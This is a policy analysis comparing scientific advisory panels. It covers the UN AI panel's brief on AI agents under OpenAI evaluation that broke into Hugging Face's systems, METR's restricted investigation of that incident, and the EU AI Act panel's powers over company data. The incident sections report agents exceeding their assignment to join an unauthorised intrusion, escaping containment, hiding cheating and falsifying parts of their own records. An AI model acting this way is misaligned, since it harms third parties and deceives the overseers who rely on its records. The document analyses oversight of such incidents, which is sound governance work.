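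Ressa addressed the question more openly in June. She told the Assembly that the panel had felt the pull of governments and of a field that depends heavily on industry money, and had to stay vigilant. "We have held the line", she said. Her frankness is welcome, but readers have only her account of what pressure there was and how members resisted it.

The dispute intensified in September. On September 21, the panel released its first thematic brief, on an incident involving OpenAI's agents (UN Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Four days later, the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

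A link through a shared funder is less direct than a job at the company, and it does not show that anyone changed a finding. It could bias a member for or against the company, since the funder may want the company to succeed or may have become one of its critics. To judge whether the link mattered, outsiders would need to know which members had such ties, what they declared, and which parts of the text they worked on.

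The panel does not appear to have adopted recusal rules or published its members' declarations since then. It could do either without waiting for governments, because the resolution leaves its working methods largely to its members.

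## The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but hundreds of them worked together on the attack, with no human directing the individual steps.

The UN AI panel chose this incident for its first thematic brief. OpenAI holds most of the records of what its agents did, and the panel has no power to demand them. The panel had to work from what the companies had published and what OpenAI had let another group see.

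### The panel published 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent in its systems, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an article from the security think tank IST. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

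| Date (2026) | Step | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI confirms that its agents were responsible | 0 |
| July 24 | OpenAI promises a technical report but gives no date | 3 |
| July 29 | OpenAI and the evaluation group METR agree terms for an outside investigation | 8 |
| Early August | OpenAI presents more details at Black Hat, a security conference | about 15 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports on the same day | 36 |
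| September 21 | The UN AI panel publishes its brief | 62 |

TEAP took about six months to produce its preliminary report on CFC-11, but its task force did its own modelling, while the UN panel summarised other people's work.

The panel's timetable depended largely on OpenAI's. The two fullest accounts came out more than halfway through the 62 days, and the panel published 26 days later. OpenAI told the press in July that it would report once its review was complete (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). If that review had lasted until October, the panel would have had to wait or write a much less detailed brief.

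The panel released the text as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York for the UN General Assembly, a good time to get their attention. But neither the press release nor the panel's web page for the brief mentions a review by outside experts, which would have been hard to fit into 26 days.

### Most of the facts came from OpenAI's records

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel does not list log inspections or staff interviews among its sources, as one would expect given its mandate to synthesise existing research.

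Readers can trace the main claims further back using METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), because METR stated what it examined, what OpenAI told it and what it agreed not to examine.

| The panel's claim | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI. The records METR read fit Hugging Face's date for the end of the attack |
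| About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | METR's count, from records OpenAI supplied |
| Agents tried to hide their cheating | METR's reading of the same records |
| Some agents risked failing their own task to help the group | METR's reading of the same records |
| The unauthorised activity began in May | OpenAI. METR's investigation covered June 26 to July 13 |
| Agents also got into an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI. METR did not investigate this |
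| Training can give agents goals that nobody intended | Wider research. METR did not investigate how training had shaped these agents |
| Basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked" | The panel's judgement, presumably from the companies' accounts. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards |

Only Hugging Face had substantial records of its own, and as the victim it had little reason to protect OpenAI. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models.

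This was a little like the air samples in the CFC-11 case, which no producer could withhold. But Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems. For the later break-in at OpenAI's research cluster, the panel had only OpenAI's account. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, outsiders might not have heard of the incident.

The panel also could not count on a regulator having the facts. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules in the European Union's AI Act, because the law exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

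OpenAI's and METR's reports of August 26 are also not fully independent, because OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims.

### METR's access depended on OpenAI's consent

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already said it wanted outsiders to fully investigate such incidents. They would establish what the agents had done and why, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

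It got the narrower kind. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about things like which models took part, what they did and whether they hid it. Six of the seven resembled questions METR had proposed itself. OpenAI asked for the other one, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They agreed to leave out:

- how the behaviour arose in training
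- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach went
- OpenAI's own investigation and the fixes it planned

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

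METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the terms. METR quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in its private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had cut nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

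OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR admitted in a footnote that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the conflict of interest is real. Investigators who need companies' permission for future work have a reason to be gentle in their current report, whether or not they are paid.

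### The first set of records was badly incomplete

METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. During that visit it received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and then about 200 more. In its first draft, on August 1, METR warned that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how complete the data were.

Two days later METR asked for a broader set, but offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying the full data would take much longer to put together.

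On its second visit, METR tested the gap in the transcripts by picking messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found that the selected transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited METR back a third time and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it found with a simple search that METR could check. METR had already seen some of them. The final collection covered just over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board.

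The extra data changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which it found in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case it saw was small, but METR could not rule out larger ones that were harder to spot. If METR had published after its first visit, the panel would have had a less accurate account to cite and no way to find out what was missing.

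OpenAI could have stopped after the first visit, and it deserves credit for continuing. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent for outside investigations. But a reader who commented on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents if companies would not agree to it.

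The reader has a point about precedent. OpenAI could no longer stay silent, because Hugging Face had reported the intrusion and people in the industry were asking for details. A company whose agents had harmed nobody outside the company would have had much less reason to let METR in.

METR's analysis had another weakness that more access alone would not have fixed. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the work to AI agents, which it found had much worse judgement than human researchers. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the incident. METR's staff read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves, and nothing suggests that the model skewed the results. But METR's estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack came from this kind of automated search, and a panel that repeats such a figure should explain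 how METR got it.

### What the panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release, co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in a real system this summer.

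The panel examined how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in more capable agents, but it did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It reported that some experts find human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped these agents, but that does not show that anyone could stop more capable ones.

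This is a sensible use of a single incident, which can show that something is possible but is weak evidence of how often it happens. The panel was more categorical in its press release, which said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The UN News story in Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), opens with the word "unravelling", so officials who read only the news got a stronger claim than the incident alone can support. At IPBES, governments would probably have debated that word at length.

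The headline was also inaccurate, because the panel made no recommendations in the brief. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and layers of safeguards, as options for governments. Panel member Qinghua Lu came closer to a recommendation in the press release, saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

The panel also noted that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. The panel itself learns about incidents only when someone publishes them.

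### Misalignment or a careless company?

Two weeks later, three of the Umeå researchers who had criticised the preliminary report criticised the brief too. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the panel had presented an ordinary failure of security and oversight as a technical mystery about AI models.

They first asked why the panel had picked this case and presented it as a problem of AI agents in particular. The panel answers that the incident is one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one way people could lose control of AI. That is a fair reason to study it, but the UN panel should explain its choice more fully than TEAP would need to, because it picks the subjects of its briefs, whereas TEAP mostly answers questions from governments. The UN panel can also pick only from incidents that somebody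 has disclosed.

Their main objection was that the panel's language moved responsibility from the company to the model. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, since agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules will take harmful shortcuts. Salvaggio (2026) had made a similar complaint in July, in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, about the panel's preliminary report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it.

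The panel had partly anticipated this criticism. It explained in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind. It added that the behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The critics quoted this passage and replied that the panel had not kept to it, for example when it wrote that some agents "willingly" gave up their own reward for the group. Their reply has some merit, because METR's records can show that an agent ran an experiment that put its own task at risk, but not that it was willing in any human sense. The panel's description of what the agents did is therefore better supported than its description of their motives.

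The press release also bears out the complaint about blame. To write that basic practices "were overlooked" leaves out who overlooked them.

METR's findings partly support both sides. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received unintentionally impossible tasks, which fits the critics' account well. But agents also wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their assignment, and then joined it. OpenAI had not asked for that, so it is hard to accept that nothing went wrong with the model.

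Both explanations could be true, since a company can be careless with a badly trained model, but they might lead governments to respond differently. If weak security was the whole problem, OpenAI could fix it with competent engineering, and the threat of lawsuits might be enough to make it do so. If training gives agents unintended goals, the barriers around them will have to hold against more capable agents each year.

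The available evidence doesn't show how much the safeguards and the training each contributed. Saxe, a security expert, told Scientific American he thought better planning could have limited the breach, but acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. METR might have investigated both the safeguards and the training, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded them. The panel and its critics therefore disagree mostly about evidence that no outsider has examined.

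The critics also accused the panel of preferring technical fixes to legal liability. They argued that liability gives governments a reason to act now without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. The panel did call civil liability an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity pay some of its costs. It also listed difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm. The panel therefore did not ignore the law, but the complaint about emphasis remains unanswered. Lawsuits would also be useful here because a court can order a company to produce its records.

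### The brief does little about the panel's own opacity

The critics' last concern was that the panel itself was opaque, a concern Tucker and colleagues had already raised in July. In September the panel repeated its earlier assurances of independence, which cover pressure from the UN but not members' own interests.

Those interests are easy to imagine in this case, because members who work for Google DeepMind and Meta were helping to assess a failure at a competitor. They may have had useful knowledge of how companies isolate agents during tests, and competitors can be good at spotting weak excuses. But readers would want to know whether these members helped write the brief. They cannot tell from the press release, which quotes Bengio and Lu, who drafted the text or whether anyone stood aside. When Ahmed made his allegations about donors four days later, the panel had no published declarations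 to cite in reply.

Bengio's strong opinions are a separate matter. He has written about deceptive AI agents on his own website, and the critics objected to his use of the word "lying". TEAP would balance such opinions by appointing members with different views, rather than by requiring recusal. The UN panel could publish its members' disagreements about this incident to show that others had balanced his views.

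### A second brief on a more public subject

The panel promised to post updated versions of the brief and keep the earlier ones available. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December, so governments still have the "advance unedited" text.

A second brief, on how countries can build up their ability to use AI, came out on November 22, a day before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. The panel found that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build narrower ones for particular tasks instead of developing frontier models (Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026)). It judged that local data and the rules for managing them are the most reusable investment, and at present the scarcest.

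Evidence on AI capacity-building is much easier to get. According to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN Innovation Network (UNIN), the panel used examples from different regions, such as national training programmes and shared computing. The panel also reported that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that in some of them users can get around safety protections more easily. A government can check this for its own languages by writing test questions with native speakers and trying them on any model it can buy or download.

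## The EU panel that bars company experts and can draw on legal powers over data

The UN AI panel relied heavily on records that OpenAI had agreed to show METR for its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The European Union has set up a panel that bars employees of AI companies. It advises a regulator that can demand such records and fine a company that refuses.

Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, provides for this scientific panel. Its main job is to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, to enforce the law. It can also support national authorities. Unlike the UN panel, it doesn't have to write a yearly assessment for governments.

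### How the Commission chooses the experts

The European Commission set the panel's rules in March 2025 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms after a public call. Each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area should have between one and three members, if it has a qualified applicant. Nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

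Member states had to approve the regulation and used that power to insist on national quotas, according to Zenner (2025) in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted more people on the panel who test such models from outside the companies.

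The Commission also controls much of how the panel works. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre act as the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest. The panel adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority, but only if the secretariat has proposed and agreed to them. The secretariat must publish the rules, and the panel reviews them at least every two years. The Commission decides who works on each task, after consulting the panel's chair.

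This is normal for a regulator's advisers, but it could be a problem if the panel thought the AI Office was being too lenient. Members can start work on a warning without being asked, but apart from travel and similar expenses, the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

### What independence means in the regulation

Under Article 10 of the regulation, a member may not be an employee of an AI provider, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The rule covers every AI provider, so it also excludes many people with no connection to frontier models. Without the qualification about independence, it might even exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, because a subscription is a contract with a provider.

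The bar lasts for the whole term, and the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) extends it back to the date of application. Former employees are eligible but must declare their previous jobs.

The declaration form goes back five years, whereas TEAP asks only about current interests. The form covers jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research funding, including funding to the candidate's institution, as well as current investments above a threshold. The Commission publishes members' declarations and warned that it would reject applicants who left the form incomplete.

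The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, had asked for stricter rules in November 2024, when the regulation was still a draft. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) made five requests, and the Commission met only one of them in full:

| What ICCL asked for | What the final regulation provides |
|---|---|
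| A declared conflict should disqualify a candidate | No automatic disqualification |
| Drop the reference to "possible conflicts of interests" when choosing members for a task | The Commission must still consider them |
| Set a deadline for the AI Office to answer the panel | Two weeks, once the request is complete |
| Publish the AI Office's decisions and reasons | The office explains refusals to the panel and reports its decisions to a board of member states, with no duty to publish |
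| Remove the references to trade secrets | The AI Office must still take them into account |

ICCL had praised the draft for making the "absence of conflict of interest" a condition of selection. It pointed out that enforcing this condition would leave no conflicts to consider when assigning tasks. The Commission removed the inconsistency by dropping the condition. It also dropped a sentence that would have barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider.

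A member may therefore own shares in an AI company if she declares them and the secretariat does not object. The EU panel is strict about jobs and contracts, but it handles other interests much as TEAP does, by disclosure and case-by-case decisions.

### Sixty members, most of them academics

The Commission appointed all 60 members on June 1, 2026, almost a year after opening applications. Every EU country has at least one member. The Commission lists 11 members as nationals of countries outside the EEA, including two each from Britain, Canada and the United States.

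Most members work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members work at a Cambridge research centre that studies the future of intelligence (University of Cambridge's *CFI members appointed to EU scientific panel*). Ten members belong to ELLIS, a network of AI researchers. One member, Mantas Mazeika, works for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

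Yoshua Bengio is also a member, and he chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He could not share confidential company documents from the EU panel with the other two, because members sign a declaration of confidentiality and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it.

Another member, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, became the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser in July and was still listed as a panel member in November. This does not breach the independence rule, which covers ties to AI providers, not to the regulator. But he now advises the office that decides whether to act on the panel's warnings.

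### How the panel can reach company data

The panel cannot order a company to do anything. It has to go through the AI Office or the Commission, and the AI Act offers several routes:

| Route | Article of the AI Act | Support needed on a panel of 60 | Who sees the company's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | 90 | A majority, or 31 members | The AI Office, if it then asks for data |
| Request for documents or information | 91(3) | One-third, or 20 members | The AI Office and up to three panel members |
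| Evaluation of a model | 92 | None, because the Commission decides | The evaluators, who may include panel members |

A qualified alert is a formal warning that the panel can send to the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel can also send one when a model seems to meet the legal test for "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model meets this test if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

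The alert must name a contact at the provider and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it acts, three panel members advise on the measures. The Commission can also classify the model as having systemic risk, which requires its provider to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

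When the panel needs company documents for one of its tasks, the regulation sets out these steps:

1. The member leading the task, called the rapporteur, gets permission from at least a third of the panel.
2. She shows that she cannot do the task without the information and is not asking for more than she needs.
3. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets and decides within two weeks.
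4. If it agrees, it can prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the company.
5. The rapporteur promises to use the answer only for the stated purpose and explains how she will keep it secure.
6. She and up to two contributors get access for a limited time.

The two weeks do not include the company's time to answer, and the AI Office can pause the period by asking the rapporteur for more details.

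Under a procedure like this, a few members of the methyl bromide committee might have checked the total American stock in confidence while the suppliers were still fighting publication. But the governments that voted on the exemptions would not have seen the figure. Similarly, if a rapporteur on the EU panel found something alarming in a company's files, the other members might have to vote on a qualified alert without reading those files.

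The Commission can also test a model itself under Article 92, or appoint experts to do so. It may do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. Evaluators can ask for access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. If the Commission appoints a panel member as an evaluator, it must check whether this would compromise the member's other work for the panel.

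### The penalties, and when they began to apply

A company that refuses a request or denies access to a model risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The Commission can also require changes that reduce the risk, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

Developers of general-purpose models have had to follow the AI Act since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not use these powers until a year later. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has since postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules on high-risk AI systems, which will apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models still began on schedule, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts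 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' consent for access, as METR did at OpenAI. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic had not given EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried officials (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). A Commission spokesperson said that from August the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

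### The Commission has asked questions, but the panel's own powers are untested

In August, the Commission sent its first requests under the new powers to more than 30 AI companies, asking about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests.

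On October 9 the panel held a special meeting on these incidents. It then helped write questions for further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission wanted to know about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. METR's agreement with OpenAI had left out some of this, including the fixes OpenAI planned.

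The Commission has not said whether a third of the panel authorised those questions under Article 91(3) or whether the AI Office invited suggestions. It also has not published the companies' answers. No qualified alert or Article 92 model evaluation appears to be public. The AI Office has begun using its power to question companies, but the formal procedures that the panel can start remain untested.

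They may stay that way for a while, because the AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". In November, campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines. They also argued that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

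Verification takes staff, and the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Doubts about whether the Act covers incidents during testing also affect the Commission's investigation, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If a company refused to answer on those grounds, a court might have to decide whether the Act applies, and that could take far longer than the two weeks the AI Office has to process a request.

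### What the panel loses by barring company staff

Someone who worked on a developer's latest model knows which tests the company runs, what records it keeps and which results worried the team. An outsider has to work out what to ask for, and a rapporteur must justify the scope of every request. The Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer, but the company has no reason to mention a failed test that nobody asked about. Engineers on the early ozone panels often volunteered that kind of information because they needed substitutes that worked.

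Former employees can fill part of the gap. Miles Brundage, for example, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Applications closed in September 2025, so even someone who left a developer just before applying would have been away for almost nine months when the panel started, and for nearly three years by the end of the term in June 2028.

The AI Office has other ways to get recent knowledge. People who work with AI companies can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool. The Commission has also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot signs that models are evading human control (The Irish Times (2026)). But neither gives the panel a member with the knowledge to point out in a meeting when a company's explanation makes no sense.

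Barring company experts avoids bias and also makes it easier to share confidential documents with the panel. A company could reasonably object if the AI Office showed its documents to a competitor's engineer. TEAP can seat competitors together because each decides what to reveal, whereas the EU panel may see documents that a company had to hand over. If the EU admitted company staff, it would probably have to keep them away from most of this material, which would make them much less useful.

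Even a strict bar allows many ties to industry. A former employee may still own shares in the company. A professor's laboratory may depend on a developer's grant made under a contract with her university. Zenner pointed out that many of the best experts have research grants from industry or contracts for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A member who signed a red-teaming contract would probably break the rule, but an expert who finished the same work a week before applying would only have to declare it.

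Zenner thinks such ties are acceptable if enough members have none and the group as a whole is impartial. That standard works for an opinion that all 60 members discuss, but at most three of them can read the documents a company hands over. The Commission chooses those three, and its choice matters more than the balance of the whole panel.

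## What the cases have in common and where AI differs

The table puts the same four questions to each panel and adds a fifth, about who must act on the answer.

| Panel | Who holds the evidence? | Who sits on it? | How does it handle conflicts of interest? | How long does an answer take? | Who must act on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAP | Companies, growers and governments, though scientists can measure the gases in the air | Experts whom governments nominate or agree to, many of them company employees | Members publish yearly declarations and stay out of some topics | Usually less than a year | The Parties, who decide on exemptions and controls |
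| IPBES | Mostly published research; many companies have no data on their effects on nature | Mostly government nominees, a few of them from companies | A committee checks confidential forms before appointment | About four years | Nobody, although governments approve the summary |
| UN AI panel | Frontier developers, for the newest models | 40 people appointed by the General Assembly, six of them in senior company posts | Members disclose interests, but there are no public declarations or recusal rules | Ten months for the first report, two for the first brief | Nobody |
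| EU panel | Frontier developers, but the Commission can demand it | 60 people chosen by the Commission, none employed by an AI provider | A bar on jobs and contracts that could affect independence, plus public declarations | Untested; the AI Office has two weeks to respond to an alert | The AI Office, which must use its powers or close the alert |

A panel that needs unpublished company data can invite the people who know it, as TEAP does, or ask a regulator to demand it, as the EU panel can. Doing both is hard, because a company's engineers would probably say less to a panel that could help get their company fined. The UN AI panel does neither properly, since it has company members but no rules for sharing confidential results.

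TEAP is quick because its committees already exist and the Parties meet every year. Having members from companies does not explain its speed, since IPBES assessments also have authors from companies and take about four years.

In every case, panels learned most when the holders of the evidence gained by sharing it, or when someone else could observe the same events. Electronics firms had a reason to share evidence because they wanted a replacement for CFC-113, and Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in. American methyl bromide suppliers, however, gained from secrecy, and governments settled three years of exemptions without the suppliers' stock figures. Five differences between ozone and AI affect how often a panel on AI could expect either condition to hold.

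### Ozone know-how was spread over many rival firms

Engineers at appliance makers, foam plants and telephone companies each knew part of how to replace CFCs, and competitors could challenge one another's claims. By contrast, only a few companies train frontier AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the three largest suppliers of general-purpose models through online interfaces have more than 60% of the world market. It added that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

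But most of the firms that shared their knowledge about CFCs used the chemicals rather than produced them. The organisers kept producers' experts off the panel in 1989, and it still found most of what it needed. A bank or hospital that builds a service on someone else's AI model is in a similar position to a refrigerator maker that used CFCs. It knows how often the model fails to follow instructions, what its own monitoring catches and what that monitoring costs. A panel on AI could fill a committee with business users and leave out the developers.

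The comparison is limited because a refrigerator maker could put a new gas in a compressor and measure how it behaved, whereas a bank that rents a closed model sees the model's answers but not its training or the developer's internal tests. The panel compared model types and rated outsiders as having no control over proprietary models and "medium" control over those with published weights.

The many people who adapt open-weight models are another source of knowledge. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI. But few of these people have had to contain hundreds of agents working together.

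Without any developer's staff, a panel could therefore learn a good deal about how safeguards perform in ordinary use, but much less about how training produces bad behaviour. The UN panel and its critics could not settle the latter question about the OpenAI incident.

### Rules created a market for substitutes

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, lists three conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed: clear scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries.

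AI does not meet the first two conditions. Experts disagree widely about the most severe risks, and nobody sells a harmless product that does everything a frontier model does. DuPont could sell substitutes once CFCs were gone, but an AI developer may only face a delay to its own product if an employee tells a panel that a safeguard fails.

Governments could create a market for safeguards even without a substitute for AI models. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models. A company that doesn't know how to do this has a reason to exchange information with others, and a company that sells a solution has a reason to explain it.

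Developers' incentives depend largely on how governments write the rule. A developer that has to show its safeguards work before releasing a model is in much the same position as a strawberry grower applying to use methyl bromide, and will present its evidence in the best light. If every developer has to meet a standard by a fixed date and none can yet, they are closer to the electronics firms that had to stop using CFC-113.

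Two other industries might have useful knowledge and different incentives:

- **Security firms** sell protection against misbehaving software, so they see where safeguards fail. They would also profit if a panel found developers' own safeguards inadequate. Rival vendors could check each other's claims, but all of them would gain from a finding that customers need to buy more protection.
- **Insurers** that cover damage by AI agents lose money if they overrate a safeguard. Their interest is therefore unusually close to the panel's. But insurers learn mostly from claims, and severe AI incidents are probably still too rare to teach them much.

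### Scientists could measure the atmosphere without anyone's consent

A panel on AI has no equivalent of the air samples that exposed the CFC-11 emissions, but outsiders can still measure quite a lot.

They can test open-weight models, for example. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that these models trail the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and that the gap would shrink quickly. A test of an open model therefore gives a panel a rough minimum for what the best closed models can do. Even a 22-month delay is shorter than the roughly five years for which the CFC-11 emissions went unnoticed.

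AI changes much faster than the atmosphere, though. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four to seven months, a lag of 5 to 22 months spans from less than one doubling to more than five. This range is rough because the two estimates come from different studies. A lag at the low end would be acceptable for most purposes, but one at the high end would leave a panel describing an earlier generation of models.

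Researchers can also learn little about safeguards from open models. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its protections, so a developer's most important safeguards may work only on a closed system. Outside evaluators can attack a closed model through its public interface, but they can examine how a developer monitors its own agents only with that developer's consent.

Incident reports could fill part of this gap. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain databases of AI incidents. But an incident reaches a database only if somebody notices and reports it, and a developer can most easily keep quiet about incidents that outsiders never see.

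Aviation has a partial solution. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, NASA came to run a safety reporting system because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. The report calls for a similar neutral body to collect information on AI risks. Such a body would probably receive more reports of near misses, but a panel could use them only if the body shared them or published summaries.

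### TEAP mostly judged alternatives, while others judged the hazard

TEAP assesses substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, while a separate panel of scientists assesses the damage to the ozone layer. An engineer from a refrigerant maker who sits on TEAP could therefore bias a forecast about propane as a substitute, but not the finding that CFCs destroy ozone.

The same 40 people on the UN AI panel assess both the dangers of AI and the safeguards against them. One of them could help estimate how dangerous her employer's products are, which is a more serious conflict of interest than helping to estimate the cost of a safeguard.

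An AI body could also separate the two questions. *International AI Safety Report 2025* partly does so, with a short update on technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The update is probably AI's closest equivalent to a TEAP report in subject, but neither of its lead writers works for a developer, so it does not show what company engineers could add.

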